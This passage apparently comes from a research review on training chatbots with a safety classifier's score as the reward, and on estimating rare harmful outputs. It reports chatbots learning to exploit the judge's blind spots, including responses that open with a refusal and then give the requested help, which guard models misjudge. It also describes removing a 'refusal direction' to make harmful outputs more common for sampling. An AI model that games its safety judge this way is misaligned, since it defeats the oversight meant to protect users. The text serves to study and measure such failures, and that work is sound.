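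Qwen3Guard doesn't seem to be much more accurate than Jev. Qwen reported an F1 score of 77.3% for Qwen3Guard on the human-labelled responses in WildGuardTest, a public test set, and Jev scored 76.8% on nearly the same responses. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. The main reason to trust Qwen3Guard more in this experiment is that the chatbots had no chance to learn its errors.

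### Why the share can rise while the amount falls

Lee and colleagues tracked two quantities, both for responses to harmful requests. The first is the share of the remaining harm that Jev confidently passes, which they call the gate-pass rate. The second is the amount of confidently passed harm as a percentage of all responses, which they call the passed-harm rate. In both cases, the gold standard decides what counts as harm. The two are related by:

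amount = share × total rate of harm

The share can therefore rise while the amount falls, if the total falls by a larger proportion. The table shows this for the main Llama run, with Qwen3Guard as the gold standard.

| Percentage of responses to harmful requests | First 50 steps | Steps 150–299 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harm | 10.3% | 3.0% | −71% |
| Harm that Jev confidently passed | 1.48% | 0.54% | −64% |
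| Harm that Jev flagged or was unsure about | 8.8% | 2.5% | −72% |

The share rose from 14.3% to 18.1%, because the harm that Jev detected fell slightly faster than the harm it missed. This increase was small enough to be chance. The effect was clearer in a second run with the same settings and a different random seed, where the share rose from 12.5% to 32.1% while the amount fell from 1.74% to 1.30%.

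Lee and colleagues call this pattern concentration. They reserve "escape" for a significant rise in the amount, meaning that the chatbot was producing more harm that Jev confidently passed. A developer who tracked only the share would have suspected escape in both runs, while one who tracked only the total would have seen a large improvement and not noticed that Jev was missing a growing share of the harm that remained.

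### Eleven runs with the probability as the reward

The researchers did 11 runs with Jev's probability as the safety reward. The runs covered both chatbots, with and without the helpfulness reward, and included three Llama runs with weaker or stronger optimization pressure. By Qwen3Guard's labels, confidently passed harm fell in all 11 runs, and the fall was statistically significant in 7. If the runs were independent and each was equally likely to go up or down, all 11 would fall about once in 2,000 attempts, but they aren't fully independent because they used the same prompts and the same judge. By gpt-oss's labels, confidently passed harm fell in 10 of the 11.

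The share instead rose in 37 of the 44 comparisons. Lee and colleagues calculated it under four definitions of harm: flagged by Qwen3Guard, flagged by gpt-oss, flagged by both, and flagged by at least one.

The amount probably fell because a refusal earns slightly more than a confident miss, even though a confident miss earns a reward of at least 0.94. Suppose that seven of the eight responses to a harmful request are refusals with a reward of 0.99, and the eighth is a harmful response that Jev rates at 0.05, for a reward of 0.95. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so the harmful response ends up about two and a half standard deviations below average. It would be just as far below if Jev had rated it at 0.99, for a reward of 0.01. Even a judge that is badly wrong about the level of risk can therefore train a chatbot away from harmful responses, provided it gives them a lower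 reward than the others in the group.

### A yes/no reward from the same judge

Lee and colleagues in effect tested this by replacing the probability with a yes/no reward on Llama. A response to a harmful request earned 1 if *p* was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so a refusal and a confident miss received the same reward. The table compares the results with those from the probability reward and from a reward based on WildGuard, another guard model. Each entry shows how much harm the training judge confidently passed, first in the early steps and then in the late ones.

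| Training reward (Llama, two runs each) | By Qwen3Guard | By gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
| Jev's probability | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.49% → 2.16% |
| WildGuard's probability | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% |
| WildGuard's probability | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

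With the yes/no reward, the amount rose significantly, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points according to Qwen3Guard's labels, and gpt-oss's labels also showed increases. The total rate of harm fell much less than with the probability reward, from 17.1% to 16.5% in one run and from 19.5% to 12.4% in the other.

Part of the problem was that the chatbot had little to learn from, because all eight responses got the same reward for 92% of the harmful requests. That figure was 70% to 75% when the reward was a probability.

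A standard benchmark would not have revealed the problem. According to the HarmBench classifier, the share of successful attacks on 300 HarmBench requests fell from 28.7% before training to 16.3% and 16.7% after it. A developer who saw only these figures would have concluded that the training worked moderately well.

The evidence against yes/no rewards in general is less clear. When Lee and colleagues used yes/no verdicts from GPT-4o mini instead of Jev's, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed rose, but not significantly, in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen2.5 runs. They didn't try Jev's yes/no verdict on Qwen2.5. When they split the prompts by topic, the significant part of the increase came from medical and mental-health requests, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points. The labels from gpt-oss show no significant change on those topics. Advice about drugs or self-harm is a plausible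 area for a chatbot to exploit, but careful readers could also disagree about which advice is harmful.

### Two gold standards that disagree

When WildGuard's probability is the reward, the result depends on the gold standard. Qwen3Guard's labels show almost no change in the amount of confidently passed harm. With gpt-oss's labels, that amount roughly doubled in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%, and rose less clearly in the other.

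Most of the responses behind the increase begin with a refusal and then give the user what they asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such late responses unsafe. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) says that guard models may misjudge this mixture of refusal and unsafe help. Developers trained both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard to recognize refusals as well as harm, so an opening refusal could mislead both. If so, the chatbot learned a response pattern that WildGuard misjudged, and Qwen3Guard was a poor gold standard for this run because it made the same mistake.

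Both gold standards did show a fall in the total rate of harm. In the run where their results differed more, the rate fell from 8.8% to 0.4% by Qwen3Guard's labels and from about 9.8% to about 3.0% by gpt-oss's. The gpt-oss rates come from dividing the amount by the share. The final estimates differed by a factor of about eight, so any claim about how much harm the training removed would depend heavily on which model the researchers had chosen beforehand.

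Lee and colleagues did not have people label any responses from these runs, so gpt-oss could be wrongly flagging refusals that merely discuss the topic. Some independent evidence supports gpt-oss, since the average harm score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests with its own automated grader, rose from 0.018 before training to 0.046 and 0.031 after it. But the rate of successful attacks on HarmBench fell to 4.0% and 6.3%, so the two benchmarks also give conflicting results.

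In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) use mathematics problems with known answers to show how large such an error can become. They repeatedly trained a small model on corrections to the answers that a checking model, GPT-4o mini, had rejected. Measured by GPT-4o mini, the error rate of the delivered answers stayed at about 3%, but measured against the answer key, it ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single training run, but the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of random seed. Safety researchers have no answer key, so the best they can do is compare several judges or ask people.

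Synthetic gold standards often disagree, as they did in Qwen's own safety training, where WildGuard was again the more lenient one. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), Llama Guard 3 agreed poorly with two large general-purpose models about the same responses. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance, was 0.24 with one model and 0.28 with the other, compared with 0.80 between the two large models. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found average harm rates of 14.2%, 7.9% and 8.6% with three judges, although the judges also received different instructions.

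In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the kappa between Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss was between 0.56 and 0.62. Two large general-purpose models might have agreed more often, which would have made the results look cleaner but a shared error harder to notice. A shared error would also have been harder to notice with two guard models.

### Misses that several classifiers share

Before training anything, Lee and colleagues used WildGuardTest to check how often other guard models miss the same harm as Jev. Jev's confident errors on that test were all missed harm rather than false alarms, so a chatbot trained with Jev as its reward could exploit only those misses.

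For a fair comparison, the researchers set the other models' thresholds so that each rated the same share of responses "unsure" as Jev did, 19.4%. Llama Guard 3 then confidently passed 29 of the 267 harmful responses, including 15 of the 30 that Jev confidently passed. If the two models' errors were independent, only about 3 would overlap. The difference is about seven standard deviations, which is too large to be a coincidence.

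But the overlap in misses could still be partly an artefact of the labels. According to *WildGuard* (2024), three people labelled each response in the test set and the majority decided. Their agreement on whether responses were harmful was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50, so some of the majority labels are probably wrong. If 14 of the 267 responses, about 5%, were actually harmless and both Jev and Llama Guard 3 had correctly passed them, Jev would have 16 real misses among the 253 harmful responses and Llama Guard 3 would have 15. If those errors were independent, the two models would share about one real miss. Adding the 14 wrong labels gives 15, the number Lee and colleagues found. Nobody has shown that the labels are this bad, but a 5% error rate is plausible for such material.

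Studies of other tasks have found similar overlaps. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev with large language models at grading essays, chatbot replies and other texts in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% that independent errors would give. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI which of two responses was better. For 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the average correlation between the models' errors, ρ, was 0.60. They convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

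*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·ρ)

For three judges with a correlation of 0.60, this is about 1.4. The majority vote was right for 68% of the pairs, slightly worse than the 71% average for a single model.

Wrong labels would also inflate these figures, because good judges would all disagree with the same wrong labels. Hossain and colleagues checked this by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which hardly changed the correlation. However, they used a group of weaker models that were wrong more than a third of the time. For models that are rarely wrong, a few wrong labels would make up a much larger share of the apparent errors.

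Raising the threshold from 0.93 to 0.99 reduced Jev's confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but it left Jev unsure about 63% of all responses. A newer version of Jev, which the researchers used for the Qwen2.5 runs, was barely better, with 29 confident misses on the same test instead of 30.

### What two people found in 200 responses

For the human audit, Lee and colleagues sampled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs. They grouped responses by the verdicts of Jev and Qwen3Guard and over-sampled the groups where harm seemed likely. Two people labelled each response independently, and when the two disagreed, the researchers used one designated rater's label. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

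| Group | Responses | Harmful by final label | Harmful by at least one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev and Qwen3Guard both passed | 98 | 2 | – |
| Jev confidently passed, Qwen3Guard flagged | 60 | 8 (13.3%) | 20 (33.3%) |
| Jev was unsure | 40 | 9 (22.5%) | 12 (30.0%) |
| Jev confidently flagged | 2 | – | – |

In the second group, which combines Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" and "controversial" labels, people confirmed 8 of 60 flags (13.3%), so counting every flag as a confident miss would overstate the number of confident misses by a factor of 7.5. Among the 18 responses labeled "unsafe", the definition used in the 11-run comparison, people confirmed 2, which gives a factor of 9. The sevenfold to ninefold overstatement comes from these two results. The 95% interval around the 13.3% allows a factor from about 4 to 20, and the exact interval for the 18 "unsafe" responses allows one from about 3 to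 70.

The "unsafe" label predicted harm no better than the "controversial" label in this group. People judged 6 of the 42 controversial responses harmful, or 14%. Jev's confident passes exclude most of the obvious cases, so Qwen3Guard's two severity levels may no longer be much help in predicting harm.

Harm is easy to overstate in this way when it is rare, as other human checks confirm. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), people labeled 1,435 responses to harmless prompts and found 45 harmful. A majority vote of automated judges flagged 352, or 7.8 times as many. The vote also missed 42% of the 45 harmful responses, so only about 26 of its 352 flags were correct.

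Where harm is common, a judge can instead understate it. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), people judged 112 of 200 responses unsafe. GPT-4o mini disagreed with the human labels on 14 responses, 13 of which were misses, which implies a sensitivity of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. By the formula for the reported rate *g*, a judge with those error rates understates harm when more than about 9% of responses are harmful and overstates it below that level. Researchers who validate a judge on a balanced sample can therefore conclude that its figures are slightly too low, then use it on a safer chatbot, where its figures are much too high.

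### How much the audit depends on the raters

Lee and colleagues' raters agreed on about 85% of the responses. But most responses were harmless, so two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 81%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.21, lower than the agreement between Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss.

The raters disagreed most about the group that mattered most, the 60 responses that Jev had passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged. They didn't both call any of these responses harmful, so under a rule that required them to agree, every flag in this group would have been wrong. The designated rater's view largely determined the 8 in the final count. If the researchers had designated the other rater, at least 12 of the 60 would have counted as harmful, and the factor by which Qwen3Guard overstated harm would have been at most 5. If they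 had counted a response as harmful when either rater did, the factor would have been 3. Qwen3Guard overstated the level of harm under all of these rules, but the audit can't establish by how much.

The same problem affects the test of stronger judges. People had labelled 10 of Jev's confident passes harmful, 8 that Qwen3Guard had flagged and 2 that it had passed. Lee and colleagues gave these 10 to GPT-4o mini, which flagged none. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each flagged only one, the same one gpt-oss had flagged. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a blind spot that even frontier models share. But the models may have been right about most of the 10 and the final labels wrong, since in every case one of the two raters had not called the response harmful. The researchers themselves suggest that these responses are borderline for people too.

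GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on the responses Jev was unsure about. It caught 8 of the 9 harmful ones, though it also flagged 26% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o mini caught 7 and flagged 58% of the harmless ones. Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge therefore seems worthwhile, but it can't catch harmful responses that Jev confidently passes, because those are never sent on.

### The harm that neither model flagged

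People also found 2 harmful responses in a sample of 98 that both Jev and Qwen3Guard had passed. Because 94.5% of the responses that both models passed were refusals, the researchers sampled mostly from the rest, choosing 83 non-refusals and 15 refusals. After weighting the two kinds by how common they were, they estimated that 0.1% of all the responses that both models passed were harmful.

That rate is low, but it applies to a very large group. In the two audited runs, about 1% of responses to harmful requests were confidently passed by Jev but labelled unsafe by Qwen3Guard. In a set of 100,000 responses, that would be 1,000, and if 11% of them were really harmful, that would be about 110 harmful responses. If both models passed another 90,000 and 0.1% of those were harmful, that would be about 90 more, nearly as many as among the flagged ones.

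Someone who had people check only the flagged responses would therefore find roughly half of the harm. They would also overestimate how much Qwen3Guard overstates the total. Its count of 1,000 is nine times the 110 harmful responses among its flags, but only five times the total of 200, because the harmful responses it misses partly offset its false alarms.

The 0.1% is very uncertain because it comes from 2 harmful responses. The count matches the published rate if both were among the 83 responses that were not refusals. In that case, sampling error alone puts the rate between about 0.02% and 0.5%, or roughly 15 to 400 harmful responses in the illustration.

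Even this range assumes that the refusals were harmless. Finding no harm in 15 refusals only rules out a harm rate above about 18%, at 95% confidence. Real refusals are very rarely harmful, but the chatbot that learned from WildGuard wrote many responses that began as refusals and then complied, and a classifier could easily count these as refusals. There is no sign that this happened in the audited runs, though 15 labels would probably not reveal it if it affected only a few percent of the responses counted as refusals.

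### Does the fall in passed harm survive the audit?

Most of the flagged passes were false alarms, so their number could have fallen largely because there were fewer false alarms. Training made refusals more common in some runs, and a plain refusal contains little for a guard model to flag. Before training, for example, Qwen2.5 refused 17.9% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. After training without the helpfulness reward, it refused 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in another.

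The audit can't show whether confidently passed harm really fell during training, because it covers only the end. By Qwen3Guard's labels, this harm fell from about 1.6% to 1.1% in the two audited runs. If 11% of the late flags were correct, the true rate at the end was about 0.12%. If only 7% of the early flags were correct, the true rate at the start was also about 0.12%, and nothing improved. Distinguishing 7% from 11% would take far more than the audit's 18 relevant labels, none of which came from the early steps.

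Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss agreed in most runs, so a real improvement is more likely than not. But the two runs that people checked are weaker evidence than the others. The fall was not statistically significant in either of them, and in one the amount rose slightly according to gpt-oss. Lee and colleagues had also trained these two chatbots with less optimization pressure than the rest, using a smaller learning rate and a penalty ten times as strong for moving away from the original model. People therefore checked the runs in which the chatbot had the least opportunity to exploit Jev's errors, and none of the runs in which the models' results indicated escape.

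Averages over the last 150 steps can also hide late changes. In the second main Llama run, HarmBench attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time at step 200 and 15.3% of the time at step 300. A developer who stopped at step 200 would have released a much safer chatbot than one who finished the run, but the average amount of passed harm would not have shown the difference.

It's also unclear how much of this applies to larger chatbots. Rajput and colleagues gave the same checking model mathematics answers from models of increasing size. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion, presumably because the larger model's mistakes were more convincing. The pattern may be different for harmful responses. But Lee and colleagues tested only two chatbots, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, mostly against a single commercial judge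 that outsiders can't inspect, and a more capable chatbot could well find errors in Jev that these two did not.

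## Estimating rare harmful outputs when a judge's verdict counts as the truth

By the end of training against Jev, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed probably made up around 0.1% of the responses to harmful requests. Measuring a rate that low by ordinary sampling takes many thousands of responses, nearly all of them harmless. Since 2024, several groups have looked for ways to use fewer samples, mostly by making the rare outputs more common and then correcting the estimate for that change. In these studies, a model judge or a fixed rule decides which outputs count.

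### What one response per prompt hides

Safety tests often collect a single response to each harmful request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much harmful output this can miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, without jailbreak wording, to five safety-trained chatbots. StrongREJECT's judge, a small fine-tuned language model, scored each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful.

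The researchers generated the single response with greedy decoding, in which the chatbot always writes the most probable next token. They then drew 10,000 random responses to each request.

| Chatbot | Requests with a flagged greedy response | Requests with at least one flag in 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
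| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is less alarming than it looks, because with enough responses, at least one flag becomes almost certain whenever *p*, the probability that a single response to the request is flagged, is above zero. A judge that wrongly flagged just one harmless response in 7,400 would also flag at least one response to 74% of the requests, even if Llama-3.1-8B never wrote anything harmful. But with Olmo, the judge's false-alarm rate can't have been much above one in 50,000 if its errors were spread evenly over the requests. Much of the Llama figure therefore probably reflects responses that really are harmful, unless Llama writes more of the borderline answers that a judge tends to misclassify.

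The probability *p* that the judge flags a response to a given request is more useful than the share of requests with at least one flagged response, but estimating *p* by plain sampling is slow. When *p* is 0.01%, a sample of 10,000 responses contains one flagged response on average, and 37% of such samples contain none.

### How importance sampling works

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, an old technique for rare events. It has three steps:

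1. Draw *k* responses from a second model that produces harmful responses often.
2. Give each response a weight, the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the second model would.
3. Add up the weights of the flagged responses and divide by *k*.

As a formula, with *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) for the probabilities that the original and the second model give to response *x*, and *h*(*x*) equal to 1 if the judge flags it and 0 otherwise:

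estimate = (1/*k*) · Σ *h*(*xᵢ*)·*p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

The second model writes *x* with probability *q*(*x*), so on average *x* contributes *q*(*x*)·*h*(*x*)·*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), which is *p*(*x*)·*h*(*x*). Summing this over all responses gives the original model's probability of writing a flagged response. The cancellation works only if the second model could also write every flagged response that the original could.

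In the invented example below, the original chatbot can refuse, answer bluntly, or answer with a disclaimer, and the judge flags both kinds of answer. The true probability of a flag is 0.1%.

| Response | Original | Second model A | Weight | Second model B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.9% | 50% | not needed | 50% | not needed |
| Blunt answer | 0.08% | 40% | 0.002 | 49.99% | 0.0016 |
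| Answer with disclaimer | 0.02% | 10% | 0.002 | 0.01% | 2 |

A sample of 1,000 responses from model A contains about 500 flagged ones, each with a weight of 0.002. These weights sum to 1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated rate of 0.1%. The standard error is about 3% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about a million responses to be as precise.

Model B produces flagged responses just as often, but it almost never writes the disclaimer. Nine in ten samples of 1,000 responses contain none with the disclaimer, and the estimate is then about 0.08%. When one turns up, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 0.28%. The average over many runs is still 0.1%, but a single run is nearly always wrong. The usual warning sign is a few very large weights, and it is missing from the nine runs in ten that are too low because every flagged response in them has the same weight.

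Long responses make such mismatches likely. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a response's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so small differences multiply. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the second model does, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

### Choosing the second model

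The ideal second model would write only flagged responses, in the same proportions relative to each other as the original model. Every weight would then equal the probability being estimated, so one response would be enough. But building that model requires already knowing the probability, so Angell and colleagues looked for a workable approximation.

They made the second model by weakening the original chatbot's tendency to refuse. They averaged the chatbot's internal activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction", and partly removed that direction while the chatbot was writing. Removing more of the direction makes flagged responses more common but moves the second model further from the original.

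Two adjustments limit how large the weights can get. The second model can mix the steered chatbot's probabilities for each token with the original chatbot's. If the original has a share α in the mixture, no token's ratio can exceed 1/α. The second model can also switch to the original chatbot after the first few tokens, which makes every later ratio exactly 1. With an equal mixture and a switch after 10 tokens, for example, no weight can exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024. An early switch can work because a chatbot that has begun to comply with a request will often continue.

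The researchers tried many combinations of steering strength, mixture and handover point on 10% of the requests. They chose the combination that gave flagged responses the highest average log-probability, with the average weighted to represent the original chatbot, and used it for all the requests. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial chatbots.

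### How accurate the estimates are

With 1,000 responses per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues conclude that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 responses are enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.01%.

The evidence is good for probabilities of 0.1% and above but weak at 0.01%, because the brute-force figures used for comparison are imprecise there. One flag in 10,000 responses gives an exact 95% interval from about 0.0003% to 0.056%, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower. The researchers acknowledge this noise. They also left out requests with no flags in the 10,000 responses, which biases the comparison, because every remaining request has a brute-force figure of at least 0.01% even if its true probability is far lower. The 5% counts only responses and leaves out the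 work of tuning the second model and calculating each response's probability under both models.

A separate test with reworded requests is more convincing. Grok-3, a chatbot from xAI, wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and the estimates for paraphrases of the same request often differed by orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the estimate for one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, while the estimate for one of its paraphrases was 19%. The researchers then chose 100 of the requests and the highest-estimate paraphrase of each, and drew 100 plain samples for each request and paraphrase. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one flagged response to 11% of the originals and 61% of the paraphrases. The method had clearly found riskier wordings, but this doesn't test its smallest estimates, one of which was 5 in a trillion, too low to confirm with any feasible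 amount of plain sampling.

Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to predict the worst case among new requests. If a share *F* of requests have a harm probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds it is 1 − *F*ⁿ. Predictions from 30% of the paraphrases matched the results for the other 70% well. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most original requests probably had paraphrases in both parts, and requests on new topics would be a harder test.

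### A less favourable retest

In October 2026, Liu, Didier and colleagues compared the method with their own in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. One test used a small story-writing model and a prompt for which about 12 in a million continuations counted as toxic. The steered model wrote toxic continuations 45% of the time, yet the estimates from repeated runs of 14,336 samples had a standard deviation of 37 in a million, about three times the true value. The calculated standard deviation for plain sampling with the same number of samples was 29 in a million.

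The steered model was still more informative in one way: only 11% of its runs returned zero, compared with an expected 84% for plain sampling. But its effective sample size, a common measure of how evenly the weights are spread, was 747. That would imply an error of about 4%, but the real spread was more than twice the average estimate. This looks like the problem with model B above.

Liu and colleagues' own method samples only from the original model. It pauses while the responses are still incomplete and sorts them into groups. It then copies some and drops others so that promising groups get more continuations, and adjusts the weights to compensate. The gain on this prompt was modest, with the best version needing about half as many samples as plain sampling.

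The other test used StrongREJECT requests with Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 samples. In the three categories in the main results, the April method's average over five runs was off by 31%, 44% and 129%, and the best version of the new method's by 14%, 16% and 26%. However, the flagged responses weren't rare. Their probabilities ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%. If each run used the full budget, the average of five plain-sampling runs would typically have been within about 9%, 7% and 28%, so this test gives little reason to prefer either method to plain sampling. In two of the categories, the steered model produced flagged responses no more often than the original, which suggests that it was poorly tuned. Angell and colleagues might have tuned it better.

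### Lower bounds that are certain to hold

An importance-sampling estimate can be far too high or too low without any sign of error. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead calculate a lower bound on the true probability.

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds one token. The probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the way. The program explores the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. When a partial response meets the definition of harm, the program adds its probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. Unexplored branches can only add to the true probability of harm, so the total is a valid lower bound however poorly the program selects branches.

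In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and allowed 1,000 generated tokens. Searching for harmful branches gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million on the probability of a flagged response. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens produced only about 70 short responses, none of them flagged, which gives an exact 95% interval from 0 to 5.2%. Together, the two methods put the probability between 0.00004% and 5.2%. The lower bound proves that the chatbot can write a flagged response, but a developer who wants to show that harm is rare needs a tighter upper bound, which the search doesn't provide.

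The guarantee also requires that once a response counts as harmful, it stays harmful whatever text follows. A list of forbidden words meets this condition, and the researchers used word lists in three experiments. In one of them, the list flagged a response that warned that hacking is illegal and then named a general-purpose networking package. A model judge might classify half a sentence as harmful but the full sentence as harmless. The total would then no longer be a valid bound for finished responses.

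### Probabilities near one in a billion

Researchers have estimated much lower probabilities by choosing events that a program can check exactly. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center started this line of work with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They fed random text to very small language models and estimated how often a particular token would be the most probable next token. The randomness came from the input, not from the model's choice of words. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to measure these probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The estimation methods they tested could use only 65,536 model calls.

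Importance sampling over the inputs did best. The alternative was to fit a statistical distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolate to the rare event, which doesn't require finding an example of it. Wu and Hilton still see promise in that approach. They give the example of a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

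Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in July in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The 2024 scoring had adjusted such zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The best method also depended on how serious each kind of error was. When overestimates and underestimates were about equally serious, their new extrapolation method usually did best. When underestimates were much more serious, as they may be for dangerous outputs, an extrapolation method from 2024 did best because it tends to overestimate. The "true" values are also imprecise for the rarest events. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a standard error of about 48%.

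Yang and colleagues have since estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion for whole responses. They retrained the model to produce the rare event more often, without using examples of it, and limited how much the model could differ from the original. For events such as particular tokens appearing, with probabilities below one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to detect that a safety measure has halved a risk.

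Exact rules can also make commercial chatbots easier to study. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often randomly constructed prompts lead to extremely long responses, using as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's weights. They caution that the results do not estimate how often such responses occur in real use.

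A program can count tokens without raising false alarms, but deciding whether a response is harmful takes judgment. Wu and Hilton suggest that a model's verdict could serve as the exact rule, for example by asking GPT-4 whether some code contains bugs. The event is then GPT-4 answering yes, and its probability may be very different from the probability that the code contains a bug.

### Fewer generations, but no fewer human labels

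When a judge is the gold standard, all these methods estimate the reported rate *g*, not the true rate *r*. In the earlier example, false alarms turned a true rate of 0.1% into a reported 1.08%. A better sampling method would measure the 1.08% more precisely, but its estimate would be no closer to the true 0.1%. Angell and colleagues' comparison with brute-force sampling can't reveal this error, because the same judge scored both sets of responses.

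Steering makes the judge's false alarms more common, as well as real harm. In the invented example, suppose the answers with a disclaimer are harmless. Model A raises their share from 0.02% to 10%, so a sample of 1,000 contains about 100 false alarms, and the estimate is 0.1% when the true rate is 0.08%. Such false alarms are plausible with the StrongREJECT judge. Its 0.75 threshold corresponds to 4 on the five-point scale in its instructions. The instructions describe scores from 2 to 4 as partial help that may be vague or incorrect. One response that scored 0.75 offered "general steps" for making a fake passport "for educational purposes", and careful readers could disagree about how harmful that is.

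Harm that the judge misses adds nothing to the estimate, because *h*(*x*) is zero for those responses, whatever their weight. If another 1% of the original chatbot's responses were harmful in a way the judge didn't recognize, the estimate in the example would still be 0.1%. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that judges miss.

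People could check the flagged responses, and steering would let them collect those from far fewer samples. At a flag rate of 0.1%, plain sampling takes 500,000 responses to produce 500 flags, while model A takes 1,000. But steering doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate what share of flagged responses are harmful. If people label 100 flagged responses and find 80 harmful, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points whether the responses came from the original chatbot or from model A. Unequal weights widen the margin because a few responses count for most of the total.

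People would have to read unflagged responses to find the harmful ones that the judge missed, and a sample drawn for one judge may contain few of them. Liu and colleagues tested something similar by lowering the toxicity threshold after drawing the samples, which made the event 6.6 times as common. The steered model's samples gave an estimate within 3% of the reference for the original threshold but less than half the reference for the lower one, because they contained too few of the continuations that the wider definition added. Samples from Liu and colleagues' own method, which draws only from the original model, stayed within about 15% of the reference. The test used a single prompt, but human readers who recognize kinds of harm that the judge misses would widen the definition in much the same way.

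In principle, people could replace the judge. They would have to label 156,500 responses for one chatbot (500 for each of the 313 requests), more than the 100,033 sentences in Redwood Research's test set.

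## How many human labels it takes to find rare remaining harm

Suppose a proxy classifier has passed 100,000 of a chatbot's responses as safe, and a stronger guard model flags 1,000 of them. The developer can pay for a few thousand human labels and wants to know how many of the 100,000 responses are harmful. The proxy's count is zero, but only because the developer discarded every response it flagged.

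### A gate that flagged nothing

In *Catching One in Five*, Sawyer Zhang, Alexander Wang and Sophie Lei tested a chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate marked each test conversation as a pass or a fail. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects.

These were mostly quality defects. For example, the chatbot lost track of what was in the cart or did not place an order the customer had confirmed. Only two of the 30 recurring problems the researchers found across all their batches concerned safety, a category that covered allergens and sold-out items.

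The gate also had no connection to the model judge that scored the conversations. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed all 220. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much a model judge overlooks, but it's a good example of an uninformative 0% result, because readers couldn't tell from that figure alone whether the chatbot was flawless or the judge's notes weren't being counted.

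### Correcting the guard model's 1%

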